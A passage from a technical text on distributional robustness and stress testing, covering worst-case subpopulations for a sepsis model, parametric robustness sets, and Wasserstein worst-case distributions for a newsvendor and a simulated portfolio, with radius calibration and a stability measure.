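Here $\mu(S,F)$ is the average loss among patients with the same shifting variables $S$ and fixed variables $F$. The cutoff $\eta(F)$ was previously one number for the whole data set. Now each value of $F$ has its own cutoff, set so that $\mu(S,F)$ exceeds it for a share $\alpha$ of the patients with that value.

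The tester therefore has to estimate two functions, one to predict the loss and one to predict the cutoff. The data splitting and the correction for errors in the predicted loss work as in Li and colleagues' method. Because test orders take only a few values, many patients of the same type have exactly the same predicted loss, and no cutoff can separate them. Subbaswamy and colleagues break these ties by adding tiny random numbers, which change the result by no more than the largest number added.

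Under certain conditions, the error shrinks as fast as Li and colleagues' does. Subbaswamy and colleagues also derive a confidence interval, but it is wide at small shares. The estimate can also be too low at small shares because a smooth loss model may average out a small region of high loss.

### A sepsis model at two hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a random forest to detect it from 17 features, covering vital signs, laboratory tests, age and sex. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital over four years, and 2.1 per cent of the visits involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for the stress test, which let laboratory test orders shift but kept age, sex and sepsis status fixed.

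The researchers then checked the result against a second hospital in the same network, with 96,574 visits and patients of similar ages. Its doctors ordered a lactate test for 23 per cent of patients, compared with 11 per cent at the first hospital. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had the same 23 per cent ordering rate when it made up 39 per cent of patients. Out of every 100 patients, it included about 9 of the 11 who had the test and 30 of the 89 who did not. The model's estimated accuracy on this subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which lay well within the 95 per cent confidence interval.

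This is a good result for a method that used no patient records from the second hospital, though it needed that hospital's ordering rate to pick the right share. The close match is partly luck. A worst case only has to be at least as bad as the real shift, so the actual accuracy could have been much higher without contradicting the theory. Sepsis was also more common at the second hospital, at 2.8 per cent of visits. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9 per cent of visits to the first hospital and 97.2 per cent of visits to the second. Some of the real drop in accuracy may therefore come from the disease rate, which the test held fixed. The result also covers only one pair of hospitals. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares constructed tests with several real shifts in chest X-rays.

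Subbaswamy and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the model would be unsafe. As the share shrank, the link between sepsis and test orders weakened in the worst subpopulation. They concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely rather than selectively, although doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly. A second random forest, trained to be stable when ordering practice changes, performed better on the worst subpopulations, and its advantage was statistically significant at shares of 0.1 and below.

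The ordinary model also beat qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, at every share. The comparison used the subpopulations that were worst for the ordinary model, which put that model at a disadvantage. But accuracy is a weak measure of safety for a disease this rare, because it counts a missed case the same as a false alarm. The worst shift can also depend on the measure, just as the worst-served group can. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, often found this for predictions used to allocate limited resources.

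### Healthy patients tested and sick patients not

A scenario can be unrealistic even when the patients stay the same. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates this with a small invented example. Half the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73 per cent of the sick patients and 27 per cent of the healthy ones. The result averages 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is a weak sign of disease.

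A model trained on these data relies heavily on whether a test was ordered. It classifies every patient without a test as healthy, and every patient with a test as sick unless the result is below −1. Among tested patients, it therefore correctly classifies 93 per cent of those who are sick but only 31 per cent of those who are healthy. Its overall accuracy is 75 per cent.

In a group of 100 healthy and 100 sick patients, the worst 20 per cent must contain 20 of each to keep the disease rate fixed. Among the healthy, the model makes mistakes only on the 27 who had a test, so the worst choice is 20 of those. Among the sick, it is wrong about all 27 who had no test, so the other 20 come from them. This subpopulation corresponds to a hospital where every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does.

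The same thing happens at any share below 27 per cent. Larger shares give milder versions, as one can calculate from the testing rates and the model's rule:

| Share of patients | Healthy patients with a test | Sick patients with a test | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 80% | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 15% |

Doctors test the healthy more often than the sick when the share of patients remaining falls below about 54 per cent. Someone who chose a share of 20 per cent because it sounded moderate would not know this, since the share doesn't describe how doctors behave.

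The same objection applies to the sepsis study when the subpopulation is small. The test was ordered for 11 per cent of patients, so a subpopulation of 10 per cent could consist almost entirely of patients who had it. The second model's clearest advantage may therefore appear only at a testing rate that no real hospital has.

### Describing the shift with two numbers

The remedy that Thams and colleagues propose is to describe the change itself with a few parameters and put limits on those. They call the resulting ambiguity set a parametric robustness set. In the example, they work with the log-odds of a test, the logarithm of the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test. The log-odds are −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones, and a shift adds

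$$\delta_0 + \delta_1 Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The first parameter changes testing for everyone, and the second changes it further for the sick. With $\delta_0 = 1$ and $\delta_1 = 0$, for instance, the testing rate rises from 27 to 50 per cent among the healthy and from 73 to 88 per cent among the sick.

Log-odds make changes to rare and common events easier to compare. Adding ten percentage points is a modest change to a rate of 60 per cent but increases a rate of 0.01 per cent about a thousandfold. When the shift is the same for everyone, each value of $\delta_0$ corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate, so a doctor can state a limit in ordinary percentages.

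Thams and colleagues imagine a tester who settles the limits with medical experts in three rounds.

1. With no limits, the worst case again has doctors testing all the healthy patients and none of the sick. Accuracy is about 16 per cent, and the experts reject the scenario.
2. The tester keeps $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1, so that testing of the sick and the healthy can't diverge so much. In the new worst case nobody gets a test. The model then classifies everyone as healthy and is right half the time, but a hospital without any testing is still hard to believe in.
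3. The tester sets $\delta_1$ to zero and lets the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 percentage points, from 50 to 30 per cent. In the worst case, 11 per cent of the healthy and 49 per cent of the sick get a test, and accuracy is 69 per cent.

The worst 80 per cent subpopulation in the table also gave an accuracy of 69 per cent, but for a different reason. In that subpopulation, doctors tested more healthy patients and fewer sick ones, whereas under the parametric shift they test fewer of both. Only the parametric shift represents the situation of a hospital that expects a shortage of tests.

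The procedure is also easy to abuse. Accuracy rose in every round, so a developer who wanted a model to pass could keep tightening the limits until it did. Thams and colleagues suggest showing the experts the shift and the loss together, but it would be safer to have them judge the testing rates before they see the loss.

### Estimating the loss from the original data

The tester still needs to estimate the model's loss under test-ordering rates that nobody has observed. The tester can reweight the original patients to match the new rates, which works well for yes-or-no variables such as test orders. With a continuous variable such as age, a few patients can receive very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. Finding the worst shift is also difficult because the reweighted loss can have several peaks.

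Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the original data by a quadratic function of the parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[\ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \delta^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta.$$

The vector $g$ measures how fast the loss starts to change as each parameter moves away from zero, and the matrix $H$ measures how that rate itself changes. The tester can calculate both from the original data. For a uniform shift in testing, with $O$ equal to 1 for patients with a test and 0 for the others, they are single numbers:

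$$g = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell, O \mid Y)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell, (O - \mathbb{E}_P[O \mid Y])^2 \mid Y\big)\big].$$

The covariance in $g$ is positive if patients who were tested have higher losses than other patients with the same diagnosis. Estimating it requires each patient's loss and a model of how often doctors order the test for each group, but not access to the diagnosis model.

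In the example, if a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, then $g$ is −0.024 and $H$ is 0.074. The approximate error rate is therefore $0.252 - 0.024\,\delta_0 + 0.037\,\delta_0^2$. At $\delta_0 = -1.05$, the limit in the third round, this gives 31.8 per cent, close to the exact 31.2 per cent. At $\delta_0 = -4$ it gives 94 per cent, although the true error rate is 48 per cent. The approximation is too high there because the quadratic keeps rising, while the true error rate levels off at 50 per cent as testing disappears.

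When there are many parameters, the tester maximises the quadratic function over all shifts whose length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is at most a radius $\lambda$. The quadratic function may also have several peaks, but efficient algorithms exist for this kind of problem. Thams and colleagues also prove a bound on the approximation error for a simple shift in one variable. The bound is small if the curvature of the loss changes little between the original and shifted data.

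### A trial with generated faces

For a larger trial, Thams and colleagues used a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They do not endorse this task, but researchers often use it to study bias. A neural network generated the faces from nine yes-or-no attributes, including gender, youth, baldness and lipstick. Because Thams and colleagues had set the attributes' probabilities themselves, they could generate new faces under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy. The shifts had 31 parameters and changed every attribute except gender. They searched for the worst shift in each of 100 samples of 1,000 images, once with the quadratic function and once with reweighting.

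At a radius of 2, the shifts from the quadratic search lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 per cent on average, and those from the reweighting search to 88.9 per cent. The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96 per cent of the samples and took a hundredth of a second, while the reweighting search took two seconds. In a typical case, the proportion of older women who were bald rose from 4.7 to 10.9 per cent and the proportion of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4 to 86.8 per cent, so the classifier evidently relied on both patterns. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered its accuracy as much.

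The trial also shows what goes wrong at larger radii. The table gives average accuracies in per cent:

| | Radius 2 | Radius 6 | Radius 8 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shift found by the quadratic search** | | | | |
| True accuracy | 87.4 | 73.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| Quadratic estimate | 86.3 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Reweighting estimate | 86.3 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| **Shift found by the reweighting search** | | | | |
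| True accuracy | 88.9 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Reweighting estimate | 82.1 | 46.3 | 26.4 | 13.0 |

At a radius of 10, the quadratic estimate was 18 points too low. Reweighting was off by almost 47 points when it was also used to choose the shift. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, in which the search favours shifts whose loss the data happen to overstate. Finding the shift with the quadratic function and then reweighting the data to measure its effect gave the best estimates, within about 2 points of the truth at every radius.

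A search can estimate a shift's effect well and still miss the worst shift. At radii of 8 and 10, the reweighting search found more harmful shifts than the quadratic search did, so a tester who used the quadratic search would have thought the classifier safer than it was.

These results are evidence about the mathematics more than about real use. The method had the correct causal diagram of the attributes because Thams and colleagues generated the data from that diagram. The relationship between a face's attributes and its appearance also stayed fixed, whereas a different camera could change it.

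### What the tester has to know

Both methods protect only against the kinds of change the tester has allowed. If the second hospital's laboratory used a machine that gave higher readings, a stress test of ordering practice would miss the problem, because it holds fixed how results depend on the patient and the order. Thams and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the specified shifts leave out important real ones.

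The person running the stress test can also be wrong about why doctors order medical tests. A shift in test orders represents a change in medical practice only if the variables held fixed include enough of what influences both the orders and the rest of the data. In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed that orders depend only on sepsis, age and sex, but doctors presumably also consider temperature and heart rate. If so, the patients without sepsis who were tested were mostly those who seemed ill, and giving them more weight to simulate wider testing makes the whole population more feverish. A hospital that actually tested more widely would reach patients who seem well, without changing anyone's temperature.

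A shift defined by parameters can still produce an impossible population. Thams and colleagues describe someone who assumes that laboratory testing depends only on disease, when it also depends on age. The shifted data then contain a different mix of ages, even though changing how patients are tested can't change their ages. The method still produces a worst-case loss for this population, and the error can't be detected from that loss.

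I would trust the parametric set more to forecast how the model would perform at a new hospital, provided the experts understand how doctors order tests. The looser set is better for discovering what the model depends on. The hospital that tests only healthy patients is absurd as a forecast, but it reveals that the model uses a test order as evidence of disease. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) deliberately uses such a reversal to test models of physiological data. It reweights held-out records so that the link between the diagnosis and the record's source is first as in training, then absent, then reversed, while the overall frequencies of diagnoses and sources stay the same. If a model's performance drops much more from the first version to the last than a control model's does, the model relies on the link. The test works even if the reversed link could never occur in practice, as long as there are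 enough records of each combination to reweight.

Causal knowledge is still the harder requirement to meet. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) points out that the true causal diagram is typically unknown and that the number of possible shifts grows exponentially with the number of variables. Its method compares data from before and after a decline in performance and tests a limited list of candidate shifts, without assuming that any of them is correct. This could expose a wrong assumption about how doctors order tests, but only after the model has been used under the new conditions.

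## An investment portfolio tested with a discrete worst-case distribution

A Wasserstein ambiguity set lets an investor test her portfolio against a year worse than any on record, which she can't do by reweighting her data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to find the worst-case distribution in such a set and test their methods on a simulated market of ten assets. They present worst-case distributions as useful for stress tests, because judging a decision requires knowing which distributions would make it perform worst.

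### A ball around the data

The nominal distribution $P$ gives each of $N$ recorded data points $z_1, \dots, z_N$ the probability $1/N$. The ambiguity set is the Wasserstein ball around it,

$$B_\varepsilon(P) = \{Q : W(P, Q) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. To describe a distribution in the ball, it is enough to state where the probability from each data point goes. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of the places where the probability from $z_i$ ends up. The worst-case problem is then to maximise the average loss

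$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[|z - z_i|\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the shop allows an average movement of 4 units. An adversary could then raise or lower demand by 4 units on each of the five days, or by 20 units on only one day. It could also spread one day's probability smoothly over a range of demands, so the ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions.

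### A price on movement

This is a search over infinitely many distributions, but a standard device from optimisation turns it into a search for one number. It replaces the limit on movement with a price, $\lambda$. The adversary may move probability as far as it likes, but its payoff becomes

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda\,(\varepsilon - \text{average movement}).$$

For every distribution in the ball, the bracket is zero or positive, so the payoff is at least as high as the average loss. The highest payoff is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case value, whatever the price.

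This bound is much easier to compute because the data points no longer share a fixed budget. For each $z_i$ separately, the adversary looks for the place where the loss minus the cost of getting there is highest. It can send all the probability from $z_i$ to that one place, since no average over several places can beat the best of them. Choosing the price that makes the bound as low as possible gives the *dual problem*:

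$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{z}\,\big[\ell(z) - \lambda\,|z - z_i|\big]\Big\}.$$

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that this equals the worst-case value if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the possible outcomes form a closed convex set. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove the equality for almost any loss function and any nominal distribution, including a smooth one.

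For the shop's order of 100, each missing unit costs 3. If the penalty $\lambda$ per unit of movement is below 3, the adversary gains from every extra unit of demand and the bound is infinite. If $\lambda$ is at least 3, moving demand brings no gain, so the inner maximum is the recorded loss and the total is $4\lambda + 24$. This is lowest at $\lambda = 3$, which gives a worst-case cost of $24 + 3 \times 4 = 36$. This value of $\lambda$ is also the sensitivity to the radius, as each further unit of average movement adds 3 to the worst-case cost.

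The same pattern holds for any convex loss if the outcomes are unrestricted, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the worst-case value is the average loss plus the steepest slope of the loss times the radius. For nonconvex losses, this sum is still an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues derive this bound from the fact that a shift of size $\varepsilon$ can change the average loss by at most the steepest slope times $\varepsilon$.

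For the shop, the steepest slope is 3 whatever the order, so the test adds 12 to the cost of every order. The worst-case costs are 36 for an order of 100, 30 for 110 and 32 for 120. The orders rank the same as on the past data, so the robust order is the best order for the past data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point this out for newsvendor problems and suggest that it may explain why decisions based on past data alone do surprisingly well there. The shop could have worked out the worst-case value from its average cost and the cost of a missing unit, so any new information has to come from the worst-case distribution.

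### Building the distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn construct the distribution with a second optimisation problem. It requires the loss to be the maximum of $K$ concave pieces, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$. The shop's loss has two, $100 - z$ for unsold units and $3(z - 100)$ for missing ones. (A straight line counts as concave.)

The problem divides the probability at each data point into $K$ parts, one for each piece. The share $\alpha_{ik}$ is the part of data point $i$ that goes to piece $k$, and $q_{ik}$ is that share multiplied by the distance it moves. The part therefore lands at $z_i + q_{ik}/\alpha_{ik}$. The adversary solves

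$$\max_{\alpha,\, q}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_{ik}\,\ell_k\!\Big(z_i + \frac{q_{ik}}{\alpha_{ik}}\Big)$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{k=1}^K |q_{ik}| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_{ik} = 1, \qquad \alpha_{ik} \ge 0,$$

and every part must land on a possible outcome.

One destination per piece is enough because the pieces are concave. Suppose the adversary sent half of a day's probability to a demand of 130 and half to 150, both on the piece for missing units. Sending all of it to 140 would require no more movement. The average loss would be the same if the piece is a straight line, and at least as high if it is any other concave curve. So the adversary needs at most $NK$ points, and the solution is a discrete distribution.

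Using $q_{ik}$ as a variable instead of the distance itself makes the problem convex. A computer can then find the true maximum, whereas earlier methods for this problem could get stuck on a lower peak. The size of the problem doesn't depend on the radius. The data points interact only through the shared limit on movement, so several computers can divide the work on a large data set.

Gao and Kleywegt show that even fewer points suffice. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists for $N$ data points, there is one with at most $N + 1$ points, in which at least $N - 1$ of the data points move whole and at most one splits in two. This is because, when movement is penalized at the right rate, each data point has one or more best destinations. The adversary can first send every point to its nearest best destination. If this uses less than the allowed movement, it can switch points to their farthest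 best destinations one at a time until it reaches the limit. It usually reaches the limit partway through a point, and only that point has to split.

A different question about the shop illustrates this. Suppose its storeroom holds fewer than 130 units, and it wants to know how often demand could reach 130. The loss is 1 on days when it does and 0 otherwise. Raising the day with demand 120 to 130 uses 2 of the 4 units of average movement. Raising the day with demand 110 to 130 would take 4 more, so the adversary uses the remaining 2 to move half of that day's probability to 130. In the worst case, demand reaches 130 on 30 per cent of days. Gao and Kleywegt note that this kind of greedy procedure, which uses the movement where it does the most damage, solves all problems about the probability of an event.

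In that worst case, demand never exceeds 130, because going further would waste movement. A real busy season would not pile up at exactly the limit of the storeroom. Discrete worst cases often have this artificial look, and drawing more samples from them doesn't help because the same few values keep coming back. (Testers who need endless new examples can use the continuous worst cases described below for image classifiers.)

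A worst-case distribution also doesn't have to be discrete. The adversary could spread the probability of the shop's busiest day evenly between 130 and 150 and still bring the average cost to 36. The theorems guarantee that if any worst case exists, a discrete one does, and discrete ones are the easiest to compute.

### New values in place of new frequencies

Unlike a reweighted scenario, a discrete Wasserstein scenario changes the days themselves and keeps their frequencies, except that at most one day may be split. The new points can lie anywhere among the possible outcomes, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this feature to people who worry about errors or small changes in the data.

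Gao and Kleywegt use a picture from a low-contrast camera, with blacks too light and whites too dark, to illustrate what reweighting gets wrong. They compare the frequencies of its 256 grey levels with those in the true picture and those in a picture too dark to show much detail. The relative entropy between the recorded picture and the true one is 5.05, but the dark picture is closer, at 2.33. A relative-entropy ambiguity set large enough to include the true picture must therefore include the dark one too. By Wasserstein distance, the true picture is correctly closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

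The difference arises because relative entropy does not account for how similar two grey levels are. Changing level 100 to 101 counts as much as changing it to 250. Some related measures do let probability move to new values, but they don't account for similarity either. Burg entropy, which is relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged, limits how much probability can move but not how far, so it would let the shop's adversary move as much probability to a demand of 10,000 as to one of 121.

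Scarf's ambiguity set, which fixes only the mean and variance, has another weakness. For the newsvendor problem, Gao and Kleywegt cite earlier work showing that its worst case has only two points, and that an order chosen for that case does poorly under more likely demand distributions. The shop's five days have a mean of 100 and a variance of 200, and for an order of 100 the worst case is a demand of either 86 or 114, with equal probability. The average cost is then 28.3, but no shop's demand takes only two values. A Wasserstein worst case stays closer to the recorded demand because every change to a recorded day counts toward a limit on total movement.

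### One value and several scenarios

The shop's worst-case cost of 36 comes from many different distributions:

| Scenario | Demand | Average movement | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much busier peak | 80, 90, 100, 110, 140 | 4 | 36 |
| Two busier days | 80, 90, 100, 120, 130 | 4 | 36 |
| A freak day | as recorded, but 2,120 on one day in 500 | 4 | 36 |
| A general rise | 84, 94, 104, 114, 124 | 4 | 29.6 |

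The general rise is not a worst case, because extra customers on the quiet days buy stock that would have gone unsold. The other three are equally bad on average, but a manager would respond differently to each. She might order more for the busiest day of the week if it could become much busier, or raise all her orders slightly if several days could. She would probably ignore a demand of 2,120, which is more than 17 times the highest on record.

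The ball contains the freak day because its radius limits only the average distance that probability is moved. A small enough share of the probability can be moved any distance, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's description of the points of a worst-case distribution as lying in the neighbourhood of the data is true only on average.

The dual problem explains why there are so many worst cases. At a dual price of 3, the adversary breaks even on every extra unit of demand on days when the shop already sells out, so the problem doesn't determine how the extra demand is divided among those days. A solver returns only one of these worst cases, and another solver might return a different one. A tester who sees only one could easily mistake its details for a finding about the shop.

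The features that all the worst cases share are more informative. Every worst case increases demand on days with a recorded demand of at least 100 and leaves the days with 80 and 90 unchanged. So the order of 100 is most exposed to growth in demand on busy days, although we can't tell from the test what that growth would look like.

Capping demand at 150 rules out the freak day but leaves the other two worst cases. A tester can also switch to the *type-2 Wasserstein distance*, which averages the squares of the movements and takes the square root, so that one long move adds more to the distance than many short ones with the same total length. With a radius of 4 under this distance, the shop has exactly one worst case, with demands of about 78, 88, 105, 115 and 125 and an average cost of 33.6. This looks more natural than a freak day, but the answer is unique because the tester chose to square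 the movements, and the shop's data provide no evidence that demand shifts in this way.

### Problems with no worst-case distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a minimal example of a problem with a worst-case value but no worst-case distribution. It has a single data point at 0 and the loss

$$\ell(z) = \max(0,\; z - 1).$$

The adversary can put a probability of $1/k$ on the point $\varepsilon k$ and leave the rest at 0. The average movement is then $\varepsilon$ and, once $\varepsilon k$ is above 1, the average loss is $\varepsilon - 1/k$. As $k$ grows, the point moves arbitrarily far from 0 and the average loss approaches $\varepsilon$. No distribution attains an average loss of $\varepsilon$, because the loss at every point other than 0 is smaller than the distance from 0, and the average movement can't exceed $\varepsilon$.

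The same thing would happen to a shop whose only record was a day with demand 80. The adversary has to raise demand by 20 before it can cause a shortage, and selling those 20 leftover units lowers the cost. This reduction matters less when the adversary moves a smaller probability farther. A demand of 2,080 on one day in 500 gives an average cost of 31.84, and 20,080 on one day in 5,000 gives 31.98. The average cost approaches 32 only as the demand grows to infinity and its probability shrinks to zero, so the limit gives a manager no scenario to plan for.

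Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, under their assumptions, a worst-case distribution exists if the possible outcomes form a bounded set or if the loss is concave. For example, if the shop with one recorded day knows that demand can't exceed 150, its worst case is a demand of 150 on about 6 per cent of days. This bound lowers the average cost from the limit of 32 to 27.4, so the shop needs a good reason for choosing 150. With a concave loss, each further step away from the data adds no more than the one before, so the adversary gains nothing by putting a small probability on remote outcomes.

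Gao and Kleywegt trace the problem to how fast the loss grows far from the data, compared with the distance. If the loss grows faster than the distance, the worst-case value itself is infinite. This happens with squared error, a common loss for prediction models. Suppose a data point is at 0 and the loss is $z^2$. Moving a probability of $\varepsilon/\rho$ from 0 to $\rho$ requires a total movement of $\varepsilon$ and produces an average loss of $\varepsilon\rho$, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large by increasing $\rho$, so even a tiny radius gives no useful bound. Their remedy is to choose a distance that grows at least as fast as the loss, such as the type-2 distance for squared error.

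Changing the distance can alter the worst-case scenario completely. For the shop with one recorded day and a radius of 4, the ordinary Wasserstein distance leads towards rare days of enormous demand. Under the type-2 distance, the worst case is a small fall in demand, from 80 to 76. The record and the order are the same in both tests, so the choice of distance alone would determine whether the manager prepares for a surge in demand or a slight fall.

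### Ten simulated assets

In their main numerical study, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose a portfolio from ten assets. Each asset's yearly return is the sum of a random factor common to all ten and a factor of its own, both normally distributed. Asset 1 has an average return of 3 per cent, asset 2 of 6 per cent, and so on up to 30 per cent for asset 10, and the risk rises with the return. The investor can't bet on falling prices. She wants to minimise

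$$\text{average loss} + 10 \times \text{average of the worst 20 per cent of losses},$$

where a loss is a negative return. To measure how far a year's returns have moved, the study adds up the absolute changes in all ten.

The slope rule shows what the adversary does to such a portfolio. Suppose an investor has 30 years of data and half her money in asset 10, and she allows an average movement of one percentage point. The adversary can lower asset 10's return by 5 points in each of the six worst years and leave everything else unchanged. The portfolio then loses another 2.5 points in each of those years. The average loss rises by 0.5 points, and the average of the worst 20 per cent rises by 2.5 points, which counts ten times. The investor's objective therefore worsens by 25.5 points. In general, it worsens by

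$$51 \times \text{largest weight} \times \varepsilon,$$

where the largest weight is the share of the money in the biggest holding.

As with the shop, other scenarios are just as bad. The adversary could instead take 30 points off asset 10's return in the single worst year, which also adds 25.5 points. This would be a crash rather than a run of mediocre results. In both scenarios, the biggest holding falls while the other nine assets perform as recorded, which may be unrealistic in a market where assets tend to fall together.

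A robust investor must weigh this penalty against her expected returns. If the radius is large, the penalty outweighs the returns, and she does best to make her largest weight as small as possible by putting 10 per cent in each asset. Her penalty for a movement of one point is then only 5.1 points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the robust portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius grows, even if no asset can lose more than its full value.

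They then ran 200 simulations for each of three sample sizes, 30, 300 and 3,000 years of data. In each simulation, they computed robust portfolios for a range of radii and measured how the portfolios performed under the true distribution, which they knew because they had designed the market. On average, the portfolio weights became more equal as the radius grew. Performance improved up to a critical radius and deteriorated beyond it. Some protection against the worst case therefore helped the investor even though the market never changed, because it kept her from relying too much on chance patterns in the data.

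The portfolio drifts to equal weights because the distance treats a one-point change in asset 1 as just as large as a one-point change in asset 10, although asset 10's return varies much more. The drift is therefore little evidence about the assets themselves. If the investor divided each change by the asset's usual variation, a large radius would instead lead her to hold more of the steadier assets. She would need to decide how to measure distance before drawing strong conclusions from the portfolio or its worst case.

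The study is also mainly about training. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn report the robust portfolios' weights, their performance and how often the guarantees held, but not the worst-case distributions behind them. It therefore supports the claim that these ambiguity sets lead to better decisions from limited data. It provides no evidence on whether the scenarios resemble anything that happens in markets. (A later study, described below, chooses a real fund portfolio with generated adverse scenarios.)

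### Calibrating the radius

The statistical rule calculates a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence, assuming that extreme returns are very rare. For $m$ assets and enough data, this radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$. With ten assets, she would need 1,024 times as much data to halve it.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using this radius in practice, for three reasons:

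- The constants in the formula are so cautious that the ball contains the true distribution far more often than the chosen confidence requires.
- The worst-case value can be a valid upper bound on the true loss even when the true distribution lies outside the ball.
- The formula ignores the particular data the investor has, which could help her choose a better radius.

They prefer to calibrate the radius on the data, and tried several ways of doing so. In the *holdout method*, the investor computes a robust portfolio on 80 per cent of the data for each of 28 candidate radii and keeps the radius whose portfolio does best on the remaining 20 per cent. In *cross-validation*, she divides the data into five parts, holds out each part in turn, averages the five chosen radii, and computes the final portfolio from all the data.

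Portfolios calibrated in this way tended to do better under the true distribution than portfolios chosen using past data alone. They also tended to outperform those from another robust method, which defines its ambiguity set with a statistical test. Cross-validation performed slightly better than the holdout method and made the guarantees considerably more reliable, but took five times as much computing.

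The best radius for performance is not necessarily large enough for a dependable guarantee. In the first experiment, the guarantee's reliability, meaning the share of simulations in which the true loss stayed below the worst-case value, rose with the radius and came close to 100 per cent near the critical radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically. An investor who needs a bound she can trust should therefore calibrate for reliability, and they propose a procedure based on resampling:

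1. Draw 50 new data sets of the original size from the data, with replacement. Each leaves out roughly a third of the original points.
2. For each new data set and each radius, compute the robust portfolio and its worst-case value, and estimate the portfolio's true loss on the points left out.
3. Choose the smallest radius at which the worst-case value exceeds the estimated loss in the desired share of the 50 data sets.
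4. Compute the final portfolio and its worst-case value from the original data with this radius.

The target reliabilities were 90 and 75 per cent, and the actual reliabilities were noticeably higher, possibly because the 50 data sets overlap, which may bias the estimated radius. This error makes the stress-test scenarios harsher than intended, which is safer than making them too mild.

All the calibrated radii shrank roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halved them. The theoretical radius shrinks more slowly because the ball must be large enough to contain the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, no distribution with $N$ points can approach a true distribution in $m$ dimensions faster than $N^{-1/m}$. But to bound the average loss of one portfolio, the ball only has to cover the error in a single number, and that error shrinks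 much faster.

With a calibrated radius, many assets and plenty of data, the true distribution will typically lie outside the ball. The worst-case value can still be a good upper bound, but the worst-case distribution can no longer be described as the worst in a set that probably contains the true one. Neither calibration nor the statistical rule protects against a change in the market, so a tester who fears one still has to choose the radius by judgement.

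In a final experiment, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used the ball to estimate the probability that a given portfolio would outperform the three riskiest assets at once. They computed upper and lower bounds on this probability and calibrated the radius for each by cross-validation. As the amount of data grew, these radii shrank faster than the radii used for choosing a portfolio. They suspect that this is because the portfolio was already fixed, so the radius had to compensate only for noise and not for the optimizer's curse. If they are right, someone who tests a finished portfolio on fresh data can use a smaller radius, and so a milder scenario, than someone who is still choosing one.

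## How small a change in the data makes a model fail

With the certificate $\alpha^*$, a tester fixes a loss limit instead of a subpopulation share. Similarly, instead of choosing a radius, a tester can fix an unacceptable loss and look for the smallest change in the data that produces it. The shop's order of 100 costs 24 on average, and each unit of average movement in demand can add at most 3. If an average cost of 30 is unacceptable, the smallest change that makes the order fail is an average movement of 2 units, such as a rise in demand from 120 to 130 on the busiest day.

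This reverses the earlier Wasserstein test by starting from a worst-case cost of 30 and finding the radius that produces it, which is 2. The tester still has to judge whether a movement of 2 units is likely, but can do so after seeing the result. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) compares this approach with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer. That finding was credible because a hidden cause, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it away.

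### Failure by reweighting alone

Namkoong and colleagues measure the change by relative entropy, so their method can only reweight. With $r$ for the failure threshold, they define the stability of a system as

$$I(r) = \min_Q \big\{ D(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ge r \big\} = \max_{h \ge 0} \big\{ h r - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{h\ell}] \big\}.$$

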